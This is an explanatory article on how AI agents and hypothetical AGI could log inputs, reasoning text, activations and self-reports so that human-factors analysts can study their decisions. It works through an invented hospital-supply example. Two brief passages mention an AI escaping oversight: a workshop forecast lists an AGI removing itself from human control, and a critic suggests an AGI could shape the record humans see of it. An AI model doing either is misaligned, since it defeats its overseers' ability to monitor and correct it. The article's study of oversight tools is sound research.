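# How artificial general intelligence could record its own thinking for human-factors analysis

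## What would it mean for an AI system to record its own thinking?

Human factors, also called ergonomics, is the study of how people, machines and organisations work together. The Human Factors and Ergonomics Society (HFES) defines it as both a science of how people interact with the other parts of a system and a profession that applies that science to design, to improve people's well-being and the system's performance. Human-factors analysts help to design cockpits and control rooms, and after an accident they try to explain why competent people did what they did. Both jobs require data about how people make decisions, what they understand about their situation and how they make mistakes. Analysts get most of this data by watching people work and asking them questions.

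An artificial general intelligence (AGI) would be an AI system able to do most kinds of intellectual work at about human level or above, though definitions vary. If such a system did the work of an air traffic controller or a purchasing clerk, analysts would want the same data about it as they do about a person. They might also have a new way to get that data, because an AI system is software and its builders could have it record what it took in, worked out and did as it went along. Most of the evidence on whether this would work comes from today's AI agents, so any conclusion about more general systems is an extrapolation.

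### Why these data are hard to get from people

Human-factors analysts have plenty of methods to choose from. *Human Factors Design Methods Review* (Salmon, Stanton and Walker, 2003) surveyed the field and found more than 200. The problem is the raw data that these methods need.

One of the review's worked examples is landing an airliner with its automatic landing system. Fifteen miles from the runway, the pilot turns a knob to bring the speed to 190 knots. A very similar knob sets the heading, and a pilot who turns that one by mistake sends the aircraft onto a heading of 190 instead of slowing it down. A cockpit camera would record this error but not the thinking behind it. The pilot might have mixed up the knobs, been attending to something else, or misunderstood what was needed at that point. Salmon and colleagues list as a general weakness of observation that analysts can record an error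 and still not know why it happened.

Observing people also changes how they behave. Control-room operators who know that someone is watching may follow every procedure exactly, to hide the shortcuts they normally take. Observation is slow as well, since an observer may wait weeks to see an emergency, and an hour of recorded audio takes about eight hours to transcribe.

Analysts study the thinking itself with a family of methods called cognitive task analysis. Gore and McAndrew (2009), in *Methods*, describe it as an attempt to identify how individual experts perform a cognitive task, through interviews, thinking aloud, the study of past incidents and observation. McAndrew used a streamlined version to study currency day traders. The trader first breaks the job into a few parts and picks out the hardest. The interviewer then asks for real occasions when experience made the difference, and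 works through a scenario to find out what a novice would get wrong. The result is a table of difficult judgements, such as telling a market rumour from a real trend, with the usual mistakes and the cues that experts rely on.

The same technique, applied to firefighters, showed that novices searching a burning building sometimes mistake their own breathing for a victim's. Experts avoid this mistake, which would be hard to detect on video, by having both partners stop, hold their breath and listen.

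Interviews depend on memory. In the 1950s the psychologist John Flanagan asked pilots about the decisions they had made in near misses, which are events that could have caused harm but did not. Gary Klein later developed this into the critical decision method, in which an analyst takes someone back through an unusual incident and asks what their goals were at each decision point, what they were looking for and how they knew they had to make a decision. Klein has also pointed out that all such methods are limited because people's memories of an incident degrade. Interviewers and interviewees also bring biases, and people who fill in questionnaires often give the answers that analysts seem to want.

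Asking people about their thinking while they work avoids the problem of memory, but the questions interrupt them. The least disruptive way is to have them think aloud. Even then, according to Salmon and colleagues, talking can change the task, and people say less when the task is demanding, which is when an analyst would most like to hear from them. Transcribing and coding twenty minutes of talk by hand can take six to eight hours.

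The results can be worth the trouble. In one analysis of drivers' commentaries, coders sorted remarks by whether they concerned noticing something, understanding it, anticipating what would happen next or carrying out an action. The first three make up what the field calls situation awareness. A driving study with two independent raters reported reliability coefficients of 0.9 and 0.7, which are respectable for data of this kind.

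All of these methods assume that language reflects thought, as Gore and McAndrew openly state. Without that assumption, an interview transcript would be evidence of little more than how people talk. It is a reasonable working assumption for human experts, with known exceptions, but researchers can't simply extend it to AI systems. Much of the research on whether AI systems' records are useful is in effect a test of this assumption.

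### How human factors came to AGI

In *Putting the humanity into inhuman systems*, Salmon, Carden and Hancock (2021) considered what fifteen categories of human-factors method could contribute to the design of an AGI, using the example of Prometheus, a hypothetical system invented by the physicist Max Tegmark. They concluded that all fifteen could contribute and that certain methods would need extending. One possible extension is to have the AGI record its own thinking. Analysts would ask the same questions about decisions, situations and errors, but would draw the answers from that record.

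Computer scientists had reached a similar idea by 2013, in an experimental design for a reasoning system that automatically collected audit trails of all its processes, including those that analysed the audit trails. The trails were meant to make successes and failures traceable, so that the system could learn from its mistakes.

Without any records, human-factors methods have to work from an imagined system. *Forecasting emergent risks in advanced AI systems* (2023) imagines an AGI called MILTON that runs the roads of an Australian state in about 2050, with control over driverless vehicles, electronic signs and surveillance. In a series of workshops, the researchers mapped the tasks involved, the people and machines that would carry them out, and the information that would have to pass between them. They then asked what would happen if those links failed, for example if MILTON could not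 communicate with its vehicles, or if the results of monitoring the roads never reached whoever was handling public relations. They identified 363 risks, some well outside the system's official goals, such as MILTON removing itself from human control.

The list is a serious forecast, but all 363 items come from expert judgement because MILTON did not exist to be observed. Records from a working system would let analysts check such a list against what actually happened.

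Human-factors specialists disagree about how far their field can go with AGI. Nancy Cooke, who studies teams of people and AI at Arizona State University, said in 2023 that she did not think AGI was possible, because people and machines are intelligent in different ways. She would prefer narrow systems that do dull, dirty or dangerous work or that complement human abilities. Mary Cummings, a roboticist, worried more about people who believed that AGI had already arrived and trusted their cars and chatbots as if it had. Catherine Burns, at the University of Waterloo, was more confident that the field's methods were solid and would extend to the new technology.

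Others thought AGI was possible but doubted that human-factors methods would suit it. Scott McLean argued that most of these methods give a static picture of a system and take a long time to apply, so they are poorly suited to a machine that learns quickly. Some also assume a hierarchy of control, while future systems may look more like networks. McLean wanted more dynamic methods that analysts can run as computer models. Gemma Read went further, arguing that a mature superintelligent system could make many traditional concepts redundant, because people would probably be unable to monitor it directly and the AGI would probably design the interface between itself and them.

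Cooke's objection hardly affects self-recording, because people would want to know why a system ordered the wrong amount of hospital supplies whether or not it was an AGI. McLean's partly supports self-recording, since a record already in digital form would remove some of the slow work of collection, though it would not help with methods that assume a hierarchy. Read's objection is the most serious, because an AGI that designs the interface through which people see it may also shape the record they see.

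### What there is to record

Most current AI agents run on a language model, a neural network that takes in text and repeatedly computes the next piece. A neural network is a very large mathematical function with adjustable numbers. While the model processes each piece of text, it computes many intermediate numbers, called activations. Many models also generate step-by-step text, called reasoning text or chain of thought, before they answer or act.

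A language model by itself only produces text. It becomes an agent when it pursues a task over many steps with tools such as a browser, a database or a command line. Ordinary software called a scaffold connects the model to these tools. When the model writes a search request, the scaffold runs the search and places the result in the model's next input. The model works from what the scaffold gives it and what it learned in training.

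So "an AI system records its own thinking" can mean several things, depending on which part does the recording.

The scaffold, or some other program, can keep an automatic log whose contents the model does not choose. Such a log resembles a flight recorder. Unlike a human observer, it never gets tired and never needs a transcript, but like an observer, it covers only what went in and what came out.

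An AI system produces reasoning text and activations as it works, so recording them only requires saving a copy, which doesn't interrupt the work. Reasoning text resembles thinking aloud, but a driver's commentary is an extra task on top of driving, whereas a model's reasoning text feeds into the rest of its computation and often helps it reach a better answer. Activations have no real equivalent in human-factors methods, because no analyst has ever had a complete set of measurements from inside an operator's head. An analyst who has a model's activations may still be unable to interpret them.

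The last kind of record is the self-report, a statement the model writes about its own reasons, knowledge or errors, either during the task or afterwards. It corresponds to the interview in human-factors analysis, and it is the only kind of record in which the system "records itself" in the everyday sense. As with an interview, the main doubt is whether the account matches what happened. Researchers call that match faithfulness, and the same doubt applies to reasoning text.

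A future AGI might not be a language model in a scaffold, and it might not reason in text that people can read, but the distinctions would probably still apply. An outside program can log the inputs and actions of any system that acts in the world, any system that computes has internal states, and any system that can answer questions can answer questions about itself.

Analysts can study a machine's mistakes without settling whether it thinks. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) uses the term "cognitive error" for an observable flaw in what an agent outputs or does, such as overlooking or misinterpreting a critical input. The category is meant to suggest hypotheses and help analysts find patterns across incidents. It does not imply that the agent has a human-like mind or that the steps in the analysis map neatly onto what the agent computes. Similarly, analysts can say that an agent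 "believed" something as shorthand for the assumption on which its actions depended.

### An invented example: the hospital order

Suppose a hospital uses an AI agent to order supplies. The agent looks up the stock of one item and gets a figure of 40 boxes. The hospital uses 10 boxes a day, so 40 would last four days. Because delivery takes only two days, the agent postpones the order.

The figure of 40 boxes is three days old. The hospital has used 30 since then, so the remaining 10 will last one day, although the agent believes it has enough for four. Even an order placed now would arrive a day after the boxes run out. By the agent's arithmetic, it could safely wait another two days to order, but that would leave the hospital without the item for three days.

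The division is correct. In situation-awareness terms, the agent misunderstood the current situation, so its prediction was wrong. An analyst needs to find out why the agent treated an old number as current. The database may have returned the number without a date. The scaffold may have dropped the date before the result reached the model. The model may have received the date and not used it. Or the model may have considered the date and wrongly concluded that somebody had restocked the shelves since then.

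Each of these faults leads to the same postponed order, but each needs a different repair. Adding a date to the database won't help if the scaffold discards it, and fixing the scaffold won't help if the model doesn't use it.

A sufficiently detailed automatic log would show whether the date ever reached the model. If it did, the reasoning text might mention a supposed restocking, which would point to the last explanation. If the text did not mention the date, the analyst would be less sure, because things a model does not write down can still influence it. The activations might hold some trace of the date, though the analyst might not be able to find it. The analyst could also ask the agent, which might reply that it had assumed the stock figure was up to date. That reply would fit the first three explanations equally well, and a model that had only the log could have written the same sentence.

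## Which parts of an AI system can be recorded?

### Recorders for aircraft and robots

The best-known machine recorder is the aircraft flight data recorder, or black box. Larger aircraft began to carry them in 1958, according to *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022). Early models stored the positions of the control surfaces and the pilots' movements of the controls. Modern ones store more than 1,000 measurements, including the crew's autopilot selections. If a pilot turned the heading knob instead of the speed knob, the recorder would show a selected heading of 190 and an unchanged speed. Like a cockpit camera, it would not show the reason for the mistake.

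Recorders have limited space, so they overwrite their oldest data. *Robot Accident Investigation* (Winfield, Winkle and colleagues, 2020) reports that aircraft recorders usually keep the last 17 to 25 hours of data, and car recorders as little as the last 30 seconds.

Winfield and Jirotka (2017), in *The case for an ethical black box*, proposed that robots carry a black box that continuously records sensor readings and relevant parts of the robot's internal state. They called it "ethical" because they thought it irresponsible to deploy a robot without one. Stanford HAI's *Should Self-driving Cars and Care-bots all Come with Black Box Recorders?* (2021) reports that others proposed recorders for a wider range of robots, even lawnmowers. According to Robohub's *A draft open standard for an Ethical Black Box* (2022), Winfield's project built and tested model recorders for two robots, the e-puck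 and the MIRO, and then drafted an open standard.

A recorder that follows the draft holds one record about the robot, one about the recording itself, and as many records of the robot's operation as fit in its memory.

| Subject | Fields |
|---|---|
| The robot | Name, version, serial number, manufacturer, operator, contact details of a responsible person |
| The recording | Number of records, position of the next one, dates and times of the oldest and newest |
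| Movement | The value demanded of each motor and the value it reached |
| Sensors | Touch, infrared, line-following, gyroscope, accelerometer, temperature, sound clips, camera images |
| Conversation | Commands to the robot and its replies, as text |
| Condition | The robot's own clock, battery level, WiFi status |
| Decisions | A code for the robot's next action, with a reason |

Manufacturers can add their own fields. All fields about the robot's operation are optional, including its decisions and the reasons for them, unlike bookkeeping fields such as times and a checksum. Winfield and colleagues suggest recording motor and short-range sensor readings every two seconds, camera images every ten seconds, and commands whenever a user gives one.

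In one sample record, two of a wheeled robot's eight infrared sensors give higher readings than the rest. The decision field contains the code 0020 and the words "obstacle detected", which mean that this robot is turning left to avoid something on its right. An investigator can check the stated reason against the sensor readings in the same record.

Data flow only from the robot to the recorder, so that recording can't affect what the robot does. The designers noticed that a robot would break this one-way rule if it read from the recorder to answer "Why did you just do that?" An AGI that consulted its own records to explain itself or learn from its mistakes would break it too.

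The 2020 paper works through an invented accident in which Rose, who lives alone with a care robot, falls in her kitchen and the robot fails to raise the alarm. The black box contains no record of the fall, but it shows that the robot kept losing its connection to the hub that relays data from sensors around the home, and that it had asked aloud for help with the problem. Investigators learned from interviews, and could not have learned from the recorder, that a cleaner had been wiping the robot with disinfectant, which had almost certainly damaged the robot's own sensors. The project later staged mock accidents with volunteers. *A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation* (Winfield, Webb and colleagues, 2024) describes one in which the investigators again combined interviews with black-box data.

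### Why a robot's decisions were easier to record

The decision field assumes that the robot's program has a step that picks one action from a list, and a condition that triggered the choice. This is true of many robots. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (Charisi, Dennis and colleagues, 2017) describes a design in which a software agent receives a list of possible actions, each marked with any ethical principles it would violate, such as "do no harm" or "do not damage property". The agent then picks the least unethical action according to a fixed ranking of the principles. A recorder could capture the reason for the action by copying the marks, the ranking and the choice.

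Nobody writes such a step into a neural network. Training adjusts billions of numbers until the network performs well, and the intermediate results have no names. In the hospital example, no variable called "the stock figure is current" switches from false to true. A language model could still fill in the decision field by writing a sentence, but that sentence would be a self-report, whereas the same field in a hand-written program would hold a copy of the program's state.

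Social robots also contain parts that are hard to interpret, such as speech recognisers. Winfield and colleagues recommended in 2020 that the black box should ideally keep both the raw sound and the text the recogniser produced. Engineers can record a language model in the same way, by saving all its inputs and outputs.

### Inputs and tool results

Whatever a model receives during a task passes through the scaffold, so the scaffold can save an exact copy. *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (2026) describes a testing system, TRACE, that does this with an add-on hidden from the agent. It saves the agent's standing instructions, the complete input assembled before each call to the model, the request as sent, every tool definition and tool call, and every change to the agent's files and stored memories. An analyst can then read what the model received at each step instead of guessing from its answer.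 But a date in the model's input may have no effect on what it does, just as a pilot may look at a dial without taking in the reading.

If the model's complete input lacked the date of the hospital's stock figure, the analyst would also need the database's reply as the scaffold received it, to tell whether the database never sent a date or the scaffold removed it. *NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026) describes an open-source recorder that captures messages where the agent's software calls a model or tool and where it connects to the network, so the recording does not depend on the scaffold's own records.

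Recording at this level can miscount calls to a model. One call can produce several network messages, for example when the software retries after a failure, and early versions of NovaFabric reported doubled call counts as a result. Recording can also change the work being recorded, just as control-room operators work differently when someone is watching. One of NovaFabric's recording routines used to read a whole reply to measure its size, so a program that expected the reply piece by piece got nothing until the end.

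When NovaFabric itself fails, it lets the agent keep working and counts the events it has lost. This makes sense for a hospital that needs its supplies, but an analyst has to check the count before concluding that an event missing from the log never happened.

Logs of this sort don't record what happens inside each tool. If somebody mistyped the stock figure into the database, the agent's log would contain the same wrong number. The log also needs to identify the model, which is difficult because a provider can change the model behind a name. TRACE therefore saves both the name the scaffold requested and the name the provider reported.

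### Timestamps and identifiers

An agent processing a loan application might make hundreds of calls to other software across several sub-agents, each handling part of the work. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026), which gives this example, describes raw agent logs as unstructured text with no common format. It also notes that companies have begun to adopt the conventions of OpenTelemetry, an open project that standardises how software records its own operation.

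OpenTelemetry's basic unit is the span, a record of one operation with a start time, an end time and an identifier. A span can also include the identifier of the operation that started it, so software can arrange a run's spans into a tree. The hospital agent's run might have one span for the whole task and, inside it, separate spans for the model call that requested the stock lookup, the lookup itself and the model call that postponed the order.

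OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* specify what agent spans should contain. Every span must name the kind of operation, the model's provider and, if the operation failed, the type of error. When available, the span also includes the agent's name, identifier and version, the conversation the span belongs to and the model requested. The conventions recommend adding the model that replied, the settings used, the reason the model stopped writing and the number of tokens (words and word fragments) it read and wrote.

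The instructions, the messages and the model's replies are recorded only if someone opts in, with a warning that they may contain sensitive information. By default, an analyst could learn that the hospital agent looked up the stock at 9:02, that the lookup took a third of a second without an error, and how many tokens the model then wrote. The trace would not contain the figure of 40 boxes or show that its date was missing. These defaults suit an engineer who wants to know why a service is slow, but a human-factors analyst would have to ask in advance for the content to be recorded. NovaFabric, by contrast, stores messages to and from the model by default, which makes privacy a more pressing problem.

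The conventions were still marked as in development when OpenTelemetry moved them to a separate repository, so the names of fields may change.

### Reasoning text

Reasoning text is easy to record, because the software that runs the model only has to save the tokens as they appear. The difficulty is getting access to it. *AgentAudit* (2026), which presents a framework for evaluating agents, includes reasoning traces in its log only "when available".

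An organisation that runs a model on its own computers can save every word the model produces, but a customer who reaches a model over the internet can save only what the developer chooses to return. When OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, it hid the full reasoning text and showed users a summary. Anthropic summarised the longer reasoning of its Claude 4 models when it released them in May 2025. A model writes these summaries, so the customer can record only a second-hand account, which could easily omit a passing remark about the date of a stock figure.

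The developer may still have the original, so investigators might need the developer's help after an accident. Investigators of self-driving car crashes have similarly needed manufacturers to give them data from proprietary loggers.

Even the full text leaves out whatever the model computed without writing it down, including the words it nearly wrote. At each step, a language model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and the software picks one, often partly at random. Saving the probabilities of the few most likely tokens takes little space and could show that the model wrote "postpone" when "order" was almost as likely.

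### Activations and the tools that read them

A language model is a stack of layers. For each token, every layer receives a list of numbers, does arithmetic on it and passes the updated list to the next layer. These lists are called activations, and their length is the model's width. The software that runs the model can record activations by copying them before it discards them, so only whoever runs the model can record them.

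The copied numbers are an exact record of the computation at those points, but they have no labels. Researchers have several ways to make them readable.

A simple one is the logit lens, which *Distributed Interpretability and Control for Large Language Models* (2026) applies to saved activations. A model's final step turns the last layer's list into a score for each possible next token. The logit lens applies that step to a list *h* from an earlier layer:

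scores = *W* · normalise(*h*) + *b*

Here *W* and *b* are the numbers the model uses in its final step. The result shows which words the model would have ranked highest if it had stopped at that layer. It is likely to leave out anything in the activations that is unrelated to the next word.

A probe looks for one particular piece of information. Engineers could prepare thousands of inputs for the hospital agent, half with a fresh stock figure and half with an old one, and save the activations at one layer for each. They would then train a small classifier to tell the two groups apart. In its usual form, the classifier multiplies each number in the list by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability:

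*p* = σ(*w* · *h* + *b*)

The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. During real work, the probe would reduce each list of several thousand numbers to one probability, such as a 90% chance that the figure is old. A probe can only detect information that someone chose to look for. A high reading shows that the probe could find the information, but not that the model used it.

Sparse autoencoders don't need a question in advance. According to *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026), a sparse autoencoder breaks the model's internal state into a weighted combination of items from a dictionary that it learned in training:

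*h* ≈ *a*₁*d*₁ + *a*₂*d*₂ + *a*₃*d*₃ + …

Each *d* is a fixed list of numbers, called a feature, and each *a* is the strength of that feature at the moment. "Sparse" means that nearly all the strengths are zero, so only a few features are active at once. Researchers label a feature by looking at the texts in which it is strong. An analyst might find a feature for out-of-date information without having looked for one. But the dictionary might not contain such a feature, and it never reproduces the activations perfectly, so it leaves out some of what the model computed.

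Natural language autoencoders replace the dictionary with ordinary English. As *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) explains, such a tool consists of two language models that start as copies of the model under study. One, the verbaliser, turns a list of activations into a written description. The other, the reconstructor, sees only the description and tries to recover the original numbers. Training then pushes both towards a smaller error:

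error = average of ‖*h* − reconstructor(verbaliser(*h*))‖²

The reasoning is that the reconstructor could not recover the numbers from a description that omitted something important. Exact copies were unstable in training, so developers first trained both models on activations paired with summaries of the preceding text. Anthropic's model Claude wrote the summaries.

The output is easy to read but sometimes includes false statements about the text the model was processing. The basic method reads one layer at one position in the text, so it captures little of an agent's run. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, extended it to combine several layers and positions and made it work better on long transcripts.

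All these readings are much smaller than the activations they come from. A hospital could compute the readings while the system runs, save them with the log and delete the activations. But if a better tool appeared a year later, nobody could apply it to the old runs.

### How much space activations need

The size of a complete set of activations follows from a simple formula, which *Distributed Interpretability and Control for Large Language Models* also uses:

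bytes = tokens × layers × width × bytes per number

Take a model with 80 layers and a width of 8,192 that stores each number in 2 bytes. One token then needs 80 × 8,192 × 2 = 1,310,720 bytes, or about 1.31 MB. The text of one token takes about 4 bytes, so the activations need more than 300,000 times as much space. A long agent run of 100,000 tokens gives these totals:

| What is saved | Size for 100,000 tokens |
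|---|---|
| The text | 0.4 MB |
| Activations from one layer | 1.6 GB |
| Activations from all 80 layers | 131 GB |
| Three sets of activations from every layer | 393 GB |

The last row is included because researchers often want more than each layer's final output. *Distributed Interpretability and Control for Large Language Models* also counts the outputs of the attention and MLP blocks, the two main components inside each layer, and calculates that even 1,500 tokens then need about 5.9 GB.

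The data from one run is manageable, but a hospital group that made 1,000 such runs would produce 131 terabytes a day, even if it recorded only a single set of activations.

Engineers can shrink these recordings. *CLT-Forge* (2026) reports that researchers who train interpretability tools typically store several terabytes of activations. Its software rounds each number to a single byte and then compresses the files, which reduces storage by up to a factor of 3.6. At best, that would shrink the 131 GB to about 36 GB.

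Keeping only the active features from a learned dictionary saves more space. *Circuit Insights* (2025) stored features for 24 million tokens in about 12 GB per layer, or about 500 bytes per token per layer. At that rate, the 80-layer model would need about 4 GB for 100,000 tokens, though a larger model would probably need a larger dictionary. However, the record permanently loses any information the dictionary doesn't capture.

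### Recomputing activations by replay

It is usually cheaper to keep the text and the model, and recompute the activations when somebody needs them. This is possible because the activations depend only on the numbers that make up the model and the tokens it has processed. An analyst gives the whole recorded run, including the words the model wrote, to the same version of the model, which recomputes the activations for every token. The model doesn't choose any words this time, so the randomness in that choice doesn't affect the result.

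A model with 80 layers and a width of 8,192, such as Meta's Llama 3 70B, has about 70 billion adjustable numbers. At 2 bytes each, they take up 140 GB, about as much as the activations from a single long run, but one copy serves every run of that version. *CLT-Forge* found that storing activations is worthwhile when researchers use them many times. Accident investigators would need the activations from only a small fraction of runs, so recomputing them when needed suits this purpose better.

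The log has to be precise for this to work. It should contain the tokens themselves, not only readable text, because software can sometimes divide the same text into different tokens. It should also include the exact model version and details of the software and hardware.

Even then, the recomputed numbers may differ slightly from the originals. Computers round the result of each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. Suppose a computer keeps three digits. If it adds 0.4 to 100, it gets 100.4, which it rounds to 100. Adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and adding that to 100 gives 100.8, which rounds to 101.

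Servers change the order of addition all the time. They process requests from several customers together in a batch, and *LLM-42* (2026) explains that the software for graphics processors (GPUs) adds numbers in different orders at different batch sizes to maximize speed. In September 2025 the AI company Thinking Machines Lab argued, in a post that Willison (2025) quotes, that the main cause is the varying load on the servers, which changes the batch size, and not parallel calculations that finish in an unpredictable order, as many engineers had thought. So the number of other customers online can alter the last digits of the hospital agent's activations. The type and number of GPUs also matter, according to *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026).

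These differences probably matter little to an analyst who recomputes activations over a fixed text. A probe might read 0.91 instead of 0.92. They matter more if the analyst has the model write its answer again to see whether it would make the same choice. When two tokens are almost equally likely, a difference in the last digits can decide which one the model writes, and *BlockLock* (2026) notes that the rest of the text then differs too. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) points out that saving the seed of the random-number generator makes the random choice between tokens repeatable but doesn't remove this numerical variation.

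Engineers can remove most of the variation, with some trade-offs. Thinking Machines Lab's approach adds numbers in the same order at every batch size, which makes it somewhat slower. *BlockLock* fixes the batch size for each installation, so the standard software produces identical results every time. *LLM-42* generates text at normal speed, checks it and goes back wherever the check finds a mismatch. This checking can be limited to the requests that need it, so a hospital could reserve exact reproducibility for requests about its most important supplies.

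Results are harder to reproduce across different hardware. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* reports identical results across three types of GPU in every configuration tested, but only for one kind of calculation in the model, its linear layers. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) concludes that exact reproduction is a tractable engineering problem, and that the open question is which parts of the process have to be deterministic and with what trade-offs. An operator has to choose those parts before the run, because fixing the order of addition afterwards would not recover the order the server originally used.

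Losing the model is more serious than losing a few digits. If a developer retires a model, nobody can recompute the activations unless someone has kept a copy. A developer can also change a hosted model without renaming it. Seyedkazemi Ardebili therefore treats rerunning a prompt on a hosted model a month later as a new experiment, and NovaFabric does not guarantee exact replay of such models. To recompute activations two years later, a hospital would have to run its own copy of the model or get the developer to preserve the version it used.

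If an analyst reruns the whole hospital agent with a live database, the agent will look up today's stock instead of the original figure of 40, and it may place a real order. NovaFabric can instead rerun the recorded program and supply the saved replies of both the model and the tools. This tests the scaffold but not the model, whose replies come from the record. If the scaffold removed the date from the database's reply in the original run, it would probably do so again in the replay. By default, the replay stops with an error if the program makes a call that has no saved reply or leaves a saved reply unused.

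Some choices made at recording time prevent the original data from being recovered later. For example, NovaFabric's lower recording levels store the results of certain tools only as digital fingerprints. A fingerprint can confirm that two results are identical, but nobody can recover a result, such as the number 40, from it.

To study the model, an analyst has to run it again, with the tools' replies taken from the record. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) proposes a replay mode that does this, so analysts can try a different model or prompt on data from real work without touching the live systems. Replay works as long as the new run makes the same tool calls. If the model tried to check the supplier's delivery times, which the original agent never looked up, the record would contain no reply.

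## How could a system record the way it reached a decision?

### What analysts ask about a human decision

The Critical Decision Method offers a ready-made list of things to record. Klein and Donald MacGregor recommended it in *Knowledge Elicitation of Recognition-Primed Decision Making* (1988) for studying highly skilled people who work under time pressure. They argued that lists of facts, rules and procedures miss much of what such experts know. Klein, Roberta Calderwood and MacGregor described the method in a 1989 journal article, after using it with fire commanders, tank platoon leaders, paramedics and others.

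*Cognitive Engineering Toolkit* (Dominguez, Bonaceto and colleagues, 2020) describes an interview that goes through a single incident four times and takes 90 minutes to two hours or more. The expert first tells the story from beginning to end. The analyst and expert then build a timeline that marks each point where the expert made a decision, took an important action or came to understand the situation differently. Next, the analyst asks detailed questions about each point, and finally asks "what if" questions.

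After a fire commander pulls her crew out of a burning house, an analyst might ask what she noticed, where her information came from, what she was trying to achieve, which other orders she considered and whether the fire resembled earlier ones. The analyst might also ask what she would have done if her radio had failed. She can only speculate, because nobody can rerun the fire, but if a machine answers a question like this, analysts can check its answer by rerunning the software with that condition changed.

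### A decision record with eight fields

A record that answers these questions has eight fields. The table shows how fully an automatic log, reasoning text and a self-report can each fill them.

| Field | Automatic log | Reasoning text | Self-report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Yes, the message or event that started the step | Sometimes | Yes, but the log is more reliable |
| Goal | Only the goal in the instructions | Often, including goals the model added | Yes |
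| Information used | Only what the model received | Only what the model mentioned | What the model names as important |
| Options considered | Only if the scaffold offered a fixed list | Those the model wrote down | Yes, but it may add options afterwards |
| Option chosen | Yes, if the choice led to an action | Usually | Yes |
| Reason | No | Often | Yes |
| Confidence | Only token probabilities | Sometimes, in words | Yes, as a number if asked |
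| What would have changed the choice | No | Rarely | Only as a prediction |

The log has no separate field for experience because a language model's experience is mostly its training, and a log of one run can't show which training examples shaped a choice. If the scaffold retrieved notes on an earlier shortage, they would count as information.

In the hospital example, suppose the log shows that the date of the stock figure did reach the model, and that the reasoning text never mentions it. The record might look like this:

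| Field | Entry | Taken from |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Daily stock check | Log |
| Goal | Avoid running out, without ordering too early | Log (instructions) |
| Information received | 40 boxes, dated three days ago; use of 10 a day; delivery in two days | Log |
| Information used | 40 boxes; use of 10 a day; delivery in two days | Reasoning text |
| Options considered | Order now; postpone | Reasoning text |
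| Option chosen | Postpone and check again tomorrow | Log |
| Reason | The stock will last four days and delivery takes two | Reasoning text |
| Confidence | 95% that the stock will last until a later order arrives | Self-report |
| What would have changed the choice | A stock of 20 boxes or fewer | Self-report |

The information field has two rows here because the difference between them is the most useful part of the record. That difference points the analyst to the date, though it doesn't prove that the date had no influence on the model. The confidence entry refers to a specific prediction that the hospital can check later, whereas "95% confident in my decision" would be much harder to check.

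Placing an order produces a tool call, but if the agent decides to postpone one, the log may show only that the run ended. The builders can avoid this by making the agent choose explicitly between "order now" and "postpone".

### How rule-based systems did it

Programmers built systems that could explain decisions long before language models existed. *Agents that Learn to Explain Themselves* (Johnson, 1994) presented Debrief, which explained the decisions of a simulated fighter pilot. The pilot ran on Soar, an architecture that represents a situation as named attributes with values, such as whether an unknown aircraft is hostile. Soar then uses rules to choose the next operation.

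Debrief recorded each important decision a program made and the attributes that had changed since the previous one, which took several hundred stored items per mission. Johnson rejected the alternative of printing the rules the program applied, because the printout contains too much detail about the implementation and too little about why the rules make sense. The program also applied more than 6,000 rules in a typical mission.

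When a user asked why the pilot had started using its weapons, Debrief restored the situation from memory and ran the pilot's own decision program on it, disconnected from the flight simulator. It first checked that the program made the same choice. Then it removed attributes of the situation one at a time and reran the decision. If the program chose something else, the missing attribute had mattered. Explaining the weapons decision took seven reruns, two to show that the enemy aircraft was relevant and five to find which facts about it were. Debrief also listed other actions, such as flying towards the enemy to close the distance, that the pilot would have taken in a slightly different situation.

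This is close to a Critical Decision Method interview in which the program answers the "what if" questions by making the decision again. Naval Reserve fighter pilots who evaluated Debrief found the explanations extremely helpful for checking the simulated pilot's performance. They often wanted to know why the simulated pilot believed something, as well as why it acted, so Johnson added explanations of beliefs.

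Debrief had two weaknesses that matter for the hospital agent. It saved the situation only after the program had chosen an operation, and by then that operation could have changed the situation. A scaffold avoids this by saving the model's input before each call. Debrief could also miss a decision that depended on something being absent, unless the programmers had given the absence an explicit value such as "unknown". If the hospital's database returned no date, recording "date: unknown" would make the absence easier to find and test than leaving a gap.

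*An Explainable Artificial Intelligence System for Small-unit Tactical Behavior* (van Lent, Fisher and Mancuso, 2004) describes a more modest recorder in another military system, Full Spectrum Command, a game that trained US Army officers to command about 120 simulated soldiers. The game logged every shot and every new or changed unit or task, producing thousands or tens of thousands of entries per mission. In the review afterwards, an officer could click on a soldier and choose from a menu of questions about the soldier's platoon, such as what its mission was and how much ammunition it had left. The system answered by filling in a prepared sentence from the log.

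The system could not run "what if" simulations. It also could not explain why a platoon should secure the area around a building before assaulting it, because the programmers had given it the order of the steps but not their purpose. Van Lent and colleagues suggested deriving both the behaviour and its explanation from general principles, using the same process. They also removed explanations of what smaller units were doing, partly because these revealed behaviour that departed from Army doctrine. The log still contained evidence of that behaviour, but officers could no longer ask about it.

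Michael Cox's program INTRO, described in *Perpetual Self-Aware Cognitive Agents* (Cox, 2005), could explain where one of its goals had come from. INTRO controls an agent that shares a corridor with a creature called the Wumpus. When the Wumpus screams, INTRO looks for an explanation and finds a stored pattern in which hunger causes screaming. It then sets itself the goal of removing the hunger and plans to feed the creature. The decision record would list the scream as the trigger, removing the hunger as the goal, and the stored pattern as the reason.

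INTRO was a toy system that Cox had hard-coded to respond to a surprise by changing the world, when the right response might have been to correct its own knowledge. But to keep this kind of record, a system only needs to be able to recount and justify its actions. Amir, Anderson and Chaudhri, in *Report on DARPA Workshop on Self-Aware Computer Systems*, distinguish this simpler ability from having a full self-model.

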